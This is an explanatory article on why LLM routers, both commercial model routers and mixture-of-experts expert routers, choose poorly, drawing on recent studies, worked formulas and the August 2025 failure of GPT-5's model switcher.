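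*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes wrong choices to noise in the training labels, since a single graded answer may be a fluke. Its method groups similar queries and trains the router on each model's average result within a group, and the paper reports clear gains over competing routers. Such noise surely exists, but Lu and colleagues also tested a router built on clusters of similar queries, and it scored about the same as the others. Training on thirteen times as many queries should also have averaged out much of the noise, but it improved results by less than half a point.

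Routers can also collapse to the cheapest model. Garg and Sagtani tested routing among four models on 3,000 queries, 79.3% of which were labelled with the smallest model. The three routers they trained chose that model almost every time, and removing input features made no difference. The routers matched the label on about 79% of queries, the same as always choosing the smallest model. On MedQA, the collapsed router scored 39.2%, against an estimated ceiling of about 83% based on exact matches with the answer key.

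### Six commercial routers against random choice

Companies sell routers as a way to cut costs, and their products may use techniques that academic papers don't describe. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They sent each router 800 queries from eight categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and tool use, and recorded which model it chose. They then ran that model themselves and graded the answer, so that prices and grading were the same for every router.

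The baseline was a router that ignored the query and picked at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that its average spending matched the commercial router's. Opus 5 was 1.6 points more accurate in these tests, and Gemini 3.7 Flash cost 96% less. At $40 per thousand queries, the random router scored 81.5%.

| Router | Settings | Cost per 1,000 queries | Accuracy | Difference from random choice | Different models chosen |
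|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 6 | $9.54 to $68.83 | 72.5% to 79.8% | −8.8 to −2.0 points | 6 to 10 |
| Azure Model Router | 2 | $15.69 to $52.09 | 72.8% to 79.3% | −8.4 to −2.2 points | 10 to 13 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | $22.91 to $27.41 | 72.5% to 77.2% | −8.8 to −4.1 points | 5 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 point | 6 |
| Nadir | 2 | $114.83 to $119.87 | 80.6% to 81.1% | −1.8 to −1.4 points | 2 to 3 |
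| OrcaRouter | 1 | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 points | 96 |

None of the 14 settings beat random choice, and 13 did significantly worse. The exception, vLLM Semantic Router, had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same benchmarks. Some routers had no access to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google had released less than two weeks before the test, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for those routers with a random pair of older models. Five settings were then level with random choice, and nine were still worse.

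These results need some discounting. The researchers chose the random pair from 26 models after measuring their cost and accuracy, hindsight that a company assembling its pool in advance doesn't have. OpenRouter's product follows its users' recent habits rather than trying to predict quality. All queries were single English questions from public benchmarks, and the routers saw no tool descriptions. The six researchers work at the company Fastino Labs and present their own router, so they have a stake in showing that existing products do badly. But they plainly report that their router did no better than random choice either.

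Wang and colleagues trace the losses to four patterns, which they call semantic matching, length reversal, roster suboptimality and difficulty blindness.

Semantic matching means sending nearly every query from one source to the same model. If the mathematics questions in the training data were hard, such a router uses an expensive, strong model even to add two small numbers. Of the 14 settings, 13 scored between 0.36 and 0.79 on a scale where 0 means that a query's source has no influence on the choice of model and 1 means that it fully determines the choice. Routing by source or task can still be useful, and in the test by Lee a fixed table of task types captured most of the possible gain. But questions from one source vary in difficulty, and within a source most of the commercial routers' choices had almost nothing to do with difficulty.

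Length reversal is a router's tendency to send queries with short answers to expensive models, even though harder queries tend to have longer answers. Routers tended to do this in five settings. It happens because providers charge more for longer answers. The usual method of scoring routers encourages it, since every answer counts equally towards accuracy while short ones cost little. Using one cheap model and one expensive one, Wang and colleagues found that giving the expensive model the fifth of queries with the shortest expected answers was only 1.6 points less accurate than giving it the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price.

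Roster suboptimality is a fault in the pool of models a router chooses from. Most of these routers have pools with many models that are both more expensive and less accurate than some other model, and each one gives the router another wrong choice. Wang and colleagues calculated how well a router would perform if it knew the true difficulty of every query. With the best pair of models, this router came within one point of its performance with the best pool of any size.

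### Why the hardest queries gain least

Unlike the other three, difficulty blindness may be a sensible response to the usual goal. Wang and colleagues compared each query's difficulty, measured by how many of their 26 models failed it, with the strength of the model the router chose. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, and no router exceeded 0.20. At 0.20, the harder of two queries gets the stronger model 60% of the time, when the queries differ in difficulty and the chosen models differ in strength.

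A formula from educational testing explains why a router might behave this way. In the Rasch model, each model has an ability $\theta$ and each query a difficulty $d$, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A model whose ability equals the query's difficulty succeeds half the time. If a strong model has ability $\theta_1$ and a weak one $\theta_2$, then sending a query to the strong model raises the chance of success by

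$$\Delta(d) = \sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d)$$

The curve $\sigma$ is steepest at zero and equally steep at equal distances on either side. The advantage $\Delta$ stops growing where the two terms fall at the same rate, and that happens halfway between the two abilities, at $d = (\theta_1 + \theta_2)/2$. Far from this point in either direction, it shrinks towards zero. With abilities of 2 and 0:

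| Difficulty | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 points |
| −1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 points |
| 3 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 22 points |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4 points |

Suppose the budget covers sending 100 queries to the strong model. Sending queries of difficulty 1 gives about 46 extra correct answers, but sending queries of difficulty 5 gives only four, about as many as sending very easy queries of difficulty −3. A router that aims for the most correct answers per dollar should therefore not send the hardest queries to the strong model.

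The test data support this. Wang and colleagues ranked the queries by difficulty and gave the expensive model one fifth of them at a time. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher (with a margin of 3.0) when the expensive model received the second-hardest fifth than when it received the hardest.

Whether a router is wrong to send a very hard question to a weaker model depends on what users want. Wang and colleagues believe that people would rather have the strongest model attempt such questions, and they propose scoring routers on whether they send them there. They acknowledge that this is a judgement and offer the change as optional. Sending these questions to the strongest model makes little difference to the number of correct answers. At difficulty 5, if the two models fail independently, both fail about 95% of the time, so nearly all errors at that level are coverage gaps.

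### Queries unlike the training data

So far the test queries have mostly come from the same sources as the training queries, but users of a deployed router bring tasks that its designers never collected. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues imitated this in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (October 2026). They used RouterBench (34,771 queries, 11 models) and SPROUT (43,887 queries, 13 models), each of which combines several well-known tests. They left out one whole test at a time, trained the routers on the rest, and then had them route the queries from the omitted test.

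Nearest-neighbour (kNN) routing works well when the router's training data includes queries from the same test as the new query. With a standard embedding trained to capture meaning, about 95% of a new query's 100 nearest training queries on RouterBench come from the same test, and 97% on SPROUT. The router is in effect looking up which model does best on that test, which helps to explain why kNN performs about as well as more complex methods.

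When the test a query comes from is missing from the training data, the router's 100 neighbours must come from other tests. On average, a single test supplies 78% of them on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT. That test resembles the query in topic or format, but its results are rarely the best predictor of how the models will compare. The neighbours therefore agree with each other but are a poor guide to which model to choose.

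Torti and colleagues scored each router by its accuracy minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty sizes. With the standard embedding, kNN did no better than using the best single model for each penalty. They tried two fixes. The first, Family Adaptation, estimates how much the new query resembles each training test and blends the models' average results on all of them, so one misleading test has less influence. The second keeps the routing rule but runs the query partway through a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and replaces the embedding with that model's internal state (a list of 3,584 numbers).

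| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| kNN, standard embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| kNN, standard embedding, neighbours with the same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| kNN, internal state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Family Adaptation, standard embedding | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Family Adaptation, internal state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

Part of the improvement comes from finding neighbours with the same answer format as the new query, multiple-choice or free-form. On RouterBench, 76% of neighbours matched in format with the standard embedding, and almost all did with the internal state. Restricting the standard embedding to neighbours with the right format recovers most of the gain on RouterBench, but only about a quarter of it on SPROUT. Answer format affects how long an answer is, and so what it costs. Better cost estimates account for more of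 the gain than better correctness estimates on RouterBench, but for less of it on SPROUT.

The gains therefore come partly from saving money. When cost was ignored, none of the routers beat the best single model on unfamiliar tests. The RouterBench figures may also slightly overstate the method's gain, because Torti and colleagues chose which internal state to use after exploring RouterBench. The gain is smaller on SPROUT, which is the cleaner test.

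*LLMRouterBench* found that changing the embedding makes little difference, which seems to contradict this. Both findings can hold if most embeddings recognise a familiar test equally well and differ only when the test is new. Predicting difficulty has the same limit. Wang and colleagues trained a predictor that also uses a language model's internal state. On a scale from −1 to 1, its agreement with true difficulty was 0.59 when the training data covered every category, but 0.12 when the query's category was missing. Among queries from one source, agreement fell less, from 0.39 to 0.28, so the predictor had mainly lost the ability to estimate each source's average difficulty. Ten times as much training data did not improve its ranking of queries within unfamiliar sources.

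Training can partly protect a router against changes in what users ask. Moslem and Kelleher describe a router whose training gives extra weight to the domains where it does worst, with a proven limit on how far it can fall short. The guarantee covers any mixture of the training domains, so it helps if users suddenly ask more questions about a domain in the training data, such as law, but not if they ask about one that was absent. A similar problem arises when the models behind a router change, because its records then describe the older versions.

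### Poor routers, or little to route?

These results could mean that routers choose models poorly and that better choices would greatly improve accuracy. They could also mean that better routing would gain little, because the choice of model hardly matters in a well-chosen pool.

The Rasch model helps separate real opportunities for routing from luck in individual attempts. If it described a pool of models perfectly, the model with the highest ability would have the best chance of answering every query correctly. Routing could save money but could never beat that model on accuracy, and the oracle's lead would come entirely from luck. Routing can improve accuracy only where some models are better at particular queries than their overall ability suggests.

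The nine models in the plateau study, which range from a small open model to large general ones and a coding specialist, do seem to differ in this way. The majority-vote check showed that luck explains little of the oracle's lead over them. The routers are therefore missing real differences between the models on that benchmark, and neither more data nor a better encoder has helped them detect many of them.

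Wang and colleagues found that the Rasch model fits the 26 models they tested well. Giving each model up to eight extra dimensions of strengths and weaknesses reduced the average prediction error (a logarithmic score, where lower is better) only from 0.27 ± 0.02 to 0.24 ± 0.02. They also built a router that chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 by predicted difficulty. Its results were within noise of random choice at every price they tried, as were those of a version given the true difficulty. They conclude that routing has little to add when the set of models is well chosen.

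That conclusion is safest for routing by difficulty. Even with a count of how many of 26 models fail a query, a router still can't determine whether Gemini 3.7 Flash would succeed where Opus 5 fails, whereas an oracle over the pair could. The weak signs of specialisation suggest that such cases are hard to predict, but not necessarily that they are rare. Wang and colleagues also note that specialisation matters more in older and more varied pools, and may matter again if companies start to train models for particular fields.

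Both readings are probably right, but for different pools of models. With a mixed pool, the possible gain is large and current routers achieve little of it. With two strong general models, a router can do little for accuracy, and most of the benefit comes from picking the right two. A team can check which case applies by comparing its router with the best single model and with random choice between two good models at the same cost. If the router does worse than random choice, Wang and colleagues think the pool is the more likely cause.

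## Why routers inside a model choose the wrong experts

A route is the set of experts that runs for one token in one layer of an MoE model. Each expert returns a vector instead of an answer, so researchers judge a route by its effect on the model's next token. Suppose a model is solving a problem correctly and has written "64 / 2 =". If the router's route gives "32" a 40% probability, and another route with the same number of experts would have given it 60%, the router chose the worse route for that token.

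### Thirty-three routes for one token

In May 2026, Yoon and colleagues used this idea to test trained routers. Their main experiment looked at the last MoE layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose router picks 8 of 128 experts:

1. The model solved 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers kept one solution per problem that reached the right answer.
2. For each token in a solution, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores.
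3. They added random noise to those scores and picked the new top eight. Doing this 32 times gave 32 alternative routes, each as cheap to run as the router's own.
4. For each of the 33 routes, they recalculated the experts' weights, ran the rest of the model unchanged, and recorded the probability of the token that came next in the solution.

They then sorted the tokens by their average probability under the 32 alternatives. Tokens above 90% are "confident", those above 50% and up to 90% are "ambiguous", and the rest are "fragile".

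| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability under the router's route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best of the 33 routes | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap | 0.2 points | 11.0 points | 20.4 points |
| Router's route is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Router's route is in the top ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |

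When the model is confident about a token, almost any route works, so the router's choice makes little difference. The router falls short on fragile tokens, where the choice of route matters. These tokens are rare, but Yoon and colleagues point to earlier research in which a few pivotal tokens largely decided whether a chain of reasoning succeeded.

The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first and 12.8 in a middle one. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the last layer does more damage because no later router can make up for its error. They changed one layer at a time, so it is unclear whether errors in several layers add up or cancel out. The last-layer gap was similar on other tests, at 19.4 points on AIME and 19.0 on HMMT, both mathematics competitions (with only ten solutions each), and 21.2 on GPQA-Diamond.

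Three other models showed the same pattern on the MATH problems. These are the results for fragile tokens in each model's last MoE layer:

| Model | Share of tokens | Router's route | Best of 33 | Gap | Router's route is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 points | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 11.8 points | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 24.9 points | 0.6% |
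| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 20.8 points | 6.4% |

OLMoE is a partial exception. Its router chose the best route about twice as often as chance, and its choice ranked in the top ten for 59% of fragile tokens.

### What the training signal leaves out

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the way MoE models learn. Training changes each router score according to how the loss would respond to a small change in that score. Here the loss $C$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. In the notation of the opening section, raising the score of a chosen expert $j$ gives more weight to its output $E_j(x)$ and less to the others, so the layer's output $h$ moves towards $E_j(x)$:

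$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_j} = g_j\,\bigl(E_j(x) - h\bigr)$$

The chain rule then gives the signal that reaches the router:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_h C \cdot \bigl(E_j(x) - h\bigr) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases}$$

In the toy layer from the opening section, experts 1 and 3 ran and the output was (0.83, −0.46). Suppose the loss would fall if the first number rose, with $\nabla_h C = (-1, 0)$. Expert 3 returned 2.0 in that position, which is above the blend, so the gradient for its score is $0.269 \times (-1) \times (2.0 - 0.83) \approx -0.31$ and training raises the score. Expert 1 returned 0.4, which is below the blend, so its score has a gradient of +0.31 and training lowers it. Suppose expert 2 would have returned 5.0. It would have helped far more than either, but the gradient for its score is zero because the layer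 never ran it.

The router can still select expert 2 later if training pushes the score of expert 1 or 3 below expert 2's. But expert 2 would then replace an expert that did badly, without any evidence that expert 2 would do well.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently derive the same zero gradient in *Router Drift Control*, and add that an expert skipped by one token can still learn from other tokens. The derivation treats the set of chosen experts as fixed. According to *ProbMoE* (2026), the full gradient has a second term for how the scores change the selection, which conventional training drops.

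Load balancing does not fill the gap. Designers usually penalise uneven use of the experts by adding this term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \lambda N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of selections that went to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both $f_i$ and $P_i$ are calculated over many tokens. Suppose token A suits expert 1 and token B suits expert 2, but the router sends each to the other's expert. Swapping the two tokens' scores would fix both routes but leave $f_i$ and $P_i$ unchanged for every expert, so the penalty would stay the same. The penalty can make idle experts run more often, but it carries no information about which tokens they would help.

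Random noise helps a little. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes routers that add noise to the scores during training, so that lower-ranked experts sometimes run. Similar tokens sent to different experts then give the router some evidence about other routes, but it still never compares two routes on the same token.

Routing also settles early in training. *Ban&Pick* (2025) cites a report that about 60% of routing decisions in OLMoE had stabilised after 1% of pre-training, and another that about 80% had stabilised in OpenMoE after 40%. The experts keep learning after that, mostly from the tokens they already receive. This may explain why routing works on common, easy tokens, because even arbitrarily chosen experts train on enough of them to handle them well. Hard tokens are more varied, and the experts train on fewer of any one kind.

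The gradient argument proves that the training signal lacks this information, but not that the lack causes the gap on fragile tokens. Training two otherwise identical models, only one of them with comparisons between routes, would test this directly. Yoon and colleagues propose training with such comparisons as the next step.

Some methods already supply part of the missing signal. *TradingMoE* (2026), a model for financial markets, runs a few randomly chosen idle experts during training. It raises an idle expert's score relative to that of the lowest-scoring chosen expert if swapping the two would probably reduce the loss. The random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average update over all idle experts, with a fraction of the computation needed to run them all. DenseMixer, which *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes, instead passes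 a gradient to every expert's routing weight. That requires every expert's output, so training loses much of MoE's computational saving.

### How much of the gap is real

The best of 33 routes will beat any one route partly because it was selected as the highest of the 33. Suppose the routes' probabilities for a fragile token follow a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the router's route is no better or worse than the others. The best route would then beat the router's by about 21 points on average. If routes vary that much, an average router would therefore show a gap of about 20 points.

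The winning route does give the token a higher probability, since the comparison holds everything else in the model fixed. But a router can learn to find better routes only if they follow a pattern. If a different random mix of experts wins on each token, the router has nothing to learn. Similarly, a lucky guess can raise an oracle's score without any model being competent.

For fragile tokens in Qwen3's last layer, the router's route ranked first among 33 routes only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. This needn't mean that the router chooses badly, because the alternatives are noisy versions of its own scores. Its route therefore sits in the middle of them and will seldom be the most extreme. It ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% by chance, and its probability stayed close to the average of the alternatives. Yoon and colleagues call the router "uninformative"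 on these tokens, which fits the data better than calling it wrong, since it seems to do about as well as a random choice among its 32 highest-scoring experts.

Next-token probability is also an imperfect measure of how good a route is. If a solution continues with "so" and another route favours "thus", the test counts that route as worse even though the reasoning is the same. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the token in the solution may have been sampled by luck. Other features of the test favour the router. The model wrote the solutions using the router's own routes, and the test tried only 32 of the 1.4 trillion possible alternatives.

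*C3PO* (2025) measured the gap on whole answers and found that the best routes would improve results by 10 to 20%. But its oracle uses the correct answer to choose routes for each test question, so luck inflates that figure too.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router could do better in practice by retraining only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. They used about 2,200 correct solutions for each of two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Wherever the model gave the next token a probability below about 90%, they sampled alternative routes. If the best of these beat the current route, training raised the scores of experts found only in the better route and lowered those of experts found only in the current one.

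Yoon and colleagues then tested both versions of each model on 60 AIME problems and 30 HMMT problems, with 160 attempts at each problem. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. The retrained versions did better at most values of K, and the 95% intervals did not overlap over part of the range. But the gains were small, and they present them only as evidence that some improvement is possible without changing any expert. The intervals reflect chance variation between attempts, not the choice of problems, so the gains may not carry over to other problems. They also compared the retrained models only with the originals, so the test does not show whether ordinary further training of the same router on the same correct solutions would have helped as much.

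The update did not close the gap on fragile tokens. When the researchers repeated the 33-route test on Qwen3, the gap was 19.2 points before the update and 20.5 after it. The router's route ranked first on 2.4% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% but still below chance. The clearest change was a drop in the share of tokens that were fragile, from 9.8% to 8.2%. A better router can help a little, but most of the 20-point gap may be impossible for any router to close.

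In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) fixed the better routes in advance rather than picking winners afterwards. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean, and reserved 4 of the 32 experts for each language. A classifier selected the half of the tokens it could most confidently match to a language, and those tokens could go only to that language's experts. The router chose freely for the rest, which included digits and punctuation. This gave a lower loss than every learned router in the study, but forcing all the tokens to follow the language rule gave the worst result.

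Learned routers can therefore fail to find a better way to divide work among experts, even when the router and experts are trained together. But the models had only one MoE layer, and ordinary text rarely divides as cleanly as eight scripts do.

### Training experts to tolerate bad routes

Another approach is to accept that routers will make mistakes and try to reduce the harm those mistakes do. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (October 2026), Teng, Li and Wen measured this harm by forcing errors, replacing the router's highest-ranked experts for each token with experts from the middle of its ranking.

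| Model | Normal loss | Loss with forced errors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.062 |
| Robust training | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.889 |

With standard training, perplexity rose from about 24 to about 1,400, meaning the model could barely predict text. The experts are therefore not interchangeable. But these forced errors are much larger than a near miss between two closely ranked experts, so the test does not measure how much ordinary misrouting harms prediction.

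Their training method, DRMoET, gives more weight to experts that do badly. After each batch, it assigns every expert a share of the loss on the tokens it processed, based on its routing weight and the size of its output. It keeps a running average $\hat{\ell}_i$ of each expert's share, then updates the expert's importance $\mu_i$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \text{softmax}(\mu + \eta\,\hat{\ell})$$

This method gives more weight to experts with higher losses, so training emphasizes the tokens they handle. The router's rule for choosing experts stays the same. Only experts that ran receive a share of the loss, so the method still gives no information about the routes the model didn't take.

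With DRMoET, the forced errors raised the loss by 4.3% less than with standard training, but perplexity still reached about 1,180. The method makes the experts only slightly more tolerant of such bad routing. The spread in loss between experts fell by more than 8%, while the average loss stayed almost the same. In a larger model with 10.3 billion parameters, the average score on seven tests of reading, science and common sense rose from 66.3% to 67.7%.

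It is unclear how much of this comes from the emphasis on weak experts. At the setting that worked best in the smaller model ($\eta = 0.001$), one expert receives 10% more importance than another only if their average loss shares differ by about 90. The loss per token was about 3, so the importances stay nearly equal unless the experts' outputs are very large.

### Expert collapse and the limits of balancing

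Shazeer and colleagues saw that popular experts tend to become more popular. If nothing checks this tendency, the router sends nearly all tokens to a few experts and the others stay undertrained. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls this routing collapse. The collapse leaves a coverage gap that a better router can't fix, because the idle experts have learned too little to be useful.

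The balancing penalty guards against collapse and also spreads work evenly across the hardware. Li points out that these aims can conflict. A model may do best when it uses some experts more than others, for instance if some topics are more common, while hardware runs fastest when every expert has the same load. If the penalty is too strong, the router sends tokens to experts that suit them less well.

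The amount of text the penalty covers strongly affects how specialised the experts become. If a system balances the load within a single Thai article, the penalty pushes Thai tokens towards experts that have learned Hebrew or Korean. If it balances over many articles in different languages, each language can keep its own experts while the total load stays even. Falke and colleagues compared 98 configurations that balanced over 1 to 64 sequences. Balancing over more sequences gave more specialised experts for the same evenness of use, while the balancing method made little difference. The findings held in a model 35 times larger. Many public training programs balance by default over the text on one device, which in large training runs is often a single sequence.

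The main alternative to a balancing penalty adjusts each expert's score directly according to its recent load, and the evidence on it is mixed. Falke and colleagues found that it matched the penalty when both balanced over the same amount of text. But *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that it also needed a weak balancing penalty. Teng and colleagues found that it scored 64.3% in their larger model, against 66.3% for the penalty. They suspect that small batches hurt its performance in their smaller model.

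A router can spread tokens evenly across experts without the experts doing different work. Suppose a model has four experts and sends each of four tokens to two of them. If tokens A and B go to experts 1 and 2, and tokens C and D go to experts 3 and 4, every expert handles two tokens, so the load is even. But experts 1 and 2 always run together, as do experts 3 and 4, so each pair acts as one larger expert. *Expert Race* (2025), which studies image generators, describes this as a four-expert model collapsing into a two-expert one.

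The penalty can even improve while the balance gets worse. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, report this failure and call it "Token Gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that a party wins many seats narrowly. It is possible because the penalty multiplies the share of tokens an expert wins by its average probability, and an expert can win often with a low average. Suppose a router sends each of ten tokens to one of two experts. Expert 1 gets a probability of 0.51 on eight tokens and 0.01 on the other two:

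| | Share of tokens | Average probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.328 |
| Expert 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.118 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is $2 \times (0.328 + 0.118) \approx 0.89$. Perfect balance would give 1.0, so the penalty is lower for a router that sends 80% of the tokens to one expert than for a balanced one. Tao and colleagues give a worked example and a single training run, so it is unclear how often this happens. Engineers can catch it by checking how many tokens each expert receives as well as the penalty.

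### When the right expert is full

A router can also choose the right expert when that expert is already full. Many systems limit how many tokens each expert can process per batch. The limit is the number of tokens each expert would get if they were spread evenly, multiplied by a "capacity factor". With 1,000 tokens, ten experts, one expert per token and a factor of 1.5, each expert can process 150 tokens. If the router sends 240 tokens to one expert, 90 of them are over the limit.

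When an expert is full, some systems send the extra tokens to the next-best expert. Others drop them, so no expert in that layer processes them before they pass to the next one. Whether a token overflows depends partly on the other tokens in the batch. *Slicing and Dicing* gives 2 as a common capacity factor, which leaves at least half of the experts' places empty but still doesn't rule out overflow.

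The evidence on whether dropping tokens does harm is mixed. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) used a capacity factor of 2 in training, dropped the excess tokens at random, and reported no effect on learning as long as the number dropped stayed reasonable. It dropped none during evaluation. Falke and colleagues found that strict capacity limits removed the benefit of specialised experts, and that models with more even, less specialised routing then had the lowest losses. The two results are compatible because specialised experts attract uneven bursts of tokens, so tight limits affect them most.

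"Dropless" methods avoid the problem by letting experts process different numbers of tokens. That can leave the rest of the system waiting for the busiest expert, so some engineers have considered capacity limits for finished models too. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) studies this trade-off in four open models, including Mixtral and OLMoE.

### The same model, different routes

The same model can send the same token to different experts depending on the software that runs it. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one piece of software (the inference engine) and train the model with another.

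Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a model's routes differ between inference and training software. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine SGLang, then ran the same text through the training software Megatron with the same weights. About 10% of routing decisions differed. For 94% of tokens, the choice of experts differed in at least one layer, and the average token had differences in about six layers. Differences spread at random at a 10% rate would affect more than 99% of tokens, so they seem to cluster on certain tokens.

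Routing errors start with rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total. This barely changes most networks, but a top-k router selects only the k highest-scoring experts. If the eighth-ranked expert in a top-8 router scores 1.0312 and the ninth scores 1.0311, a rounding difference can swap them, and the changed output then alters the scores in later layers.

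The effect was visible in the model's predictions. The KL divergence between the two programs, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model without experts. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

A swap between two closely ranked experts isn't necessarily misrouting, since either may process the token equally well. The harm comes when training updates experts that did not produce the answer. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, ordinary training collapsed after 60 steps. Their remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records the experts used for each answer and makes the training software use the same ones. With replay, the KL divergence fell to 0.00075 and the run completed all 180 steps. Its best scores on mathematics tests averaged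 71.8%, up from 62.2%, and training ran only about 3% slower. Some runs without replay also stayed stable when they used other corrections.

Jin and colleagues object that replay distorts training in another way. The model changes as it trains, so its current router might choose an expert that wasn't used for the recorded answer. Under replay, that expert gets no gradient from the token because the token isn't routed to it. Their method lets the current router choose the experts. It measures how much expert use has shifted for each answer since the model wrote it, and leaves out the roughly 8% of answers with the largest shifts.

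In one test, a model trained on answers from slightly older versions of itself. With the new method, it averaged 65.4% on two AIME competitions, compared with 60.9% with replay. The new method always included a standard correction for changed token probabilities, which the replay runs lacked, so the fairer comparison is with that correction alone, which scored 59.9%. On logic puzzles in the same setting, the new method scored slightly lower than both replay and the correction alone.

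The two groups also disagree about how well replay works. It beat the probability correction in most of the experiments by Ma and colleagues but did worse in most of those by Jin and colleagues. Jin and colleagues ran the inference engine at lower numerical precision and started from a different version of the model, and either difference could explain the disagreement. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a production training system that offers replay as an option, and warns that replay may help little when answers come from older versions of the model, because much of the mismatch then has other causes.

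## Outages, misdelivery and inputs crafted to change the route

The commercial routers that did worse than random choice were running as their makers intended. Even with a much better routing rule, a request can reach the wrong expert because the router is down, another part of the system delivers the request to the wrong machine, or someone has altered the request to change the router's choice. Each cause leaves different evidence and needs a different repair.

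| Cause | What happens | How engineers can find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rule | The router works as designed but picks an expert that fails | Run the other experts on the same queries and grade the answers | Retrain the router or change its threshold |
| Outage | Nothing chooses, and requests go to a default expert | Compare each expert's share of the traffic with its usual share | Restore the router |
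| Misdelivery | The rule is right, but the request reaches another server | Compare the intended server with the one that answered | Correct the delivery system |
| Crafted input | Someone alters the request and the router chooses differently | Screen requests before they reach the router | Block altered requests and protect every expert equally |

An outage or a misdelivery should show up in traffic records, even if no one evaluates the answers. But in two cases from August 2025, the first public sign was users complaining that answers had got worse.

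### ChatGPT's switcher fails

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users. The company described it in its *ChatGPT release notes* as "a single auto-switching system". A switcher chose between several models, some of which answered at once while others spent extra computing time on reasoning first. Paying subscribers could also select the reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking, manually.

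GPT-5's switcher broke on launch day. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote the next day that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Axios reported in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* that some queries did not reach the reasoning model as they should have, and that users posted examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography.

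ChatGPT kept answering throughout, so users had no error message to report. Suppose 20% of questions need the reasoning model, which gets 90% of them right, while the fast model gets 50% of them right. On all other questions, the fast model is right 95% of the time. With a working switcher, overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 94\%$. If everything goes to the fast model, accuracy falls to 86%. Most people would get the same answers as before, and the rest would get fluent but wrong replies. The failure would be easier to see in the traffic records, where the reasoning model's share would drop from 20% to zero.

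On the first day, users also had no earlier GPT-5 answers to compare with, and ChatGPT did not make clear which model had replied, so the fast model seemed to them to be the whole of GPT-5.

The outage may not explain all the complaints. In the same post, Altman announced changes to the "decision boundary", which determines whether a query goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. That suggests the boundary was also misrouting some queries when the switcher worked. He did not say how many hours the outage lasted or how many queries it affected, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many bad answers came from each cause.

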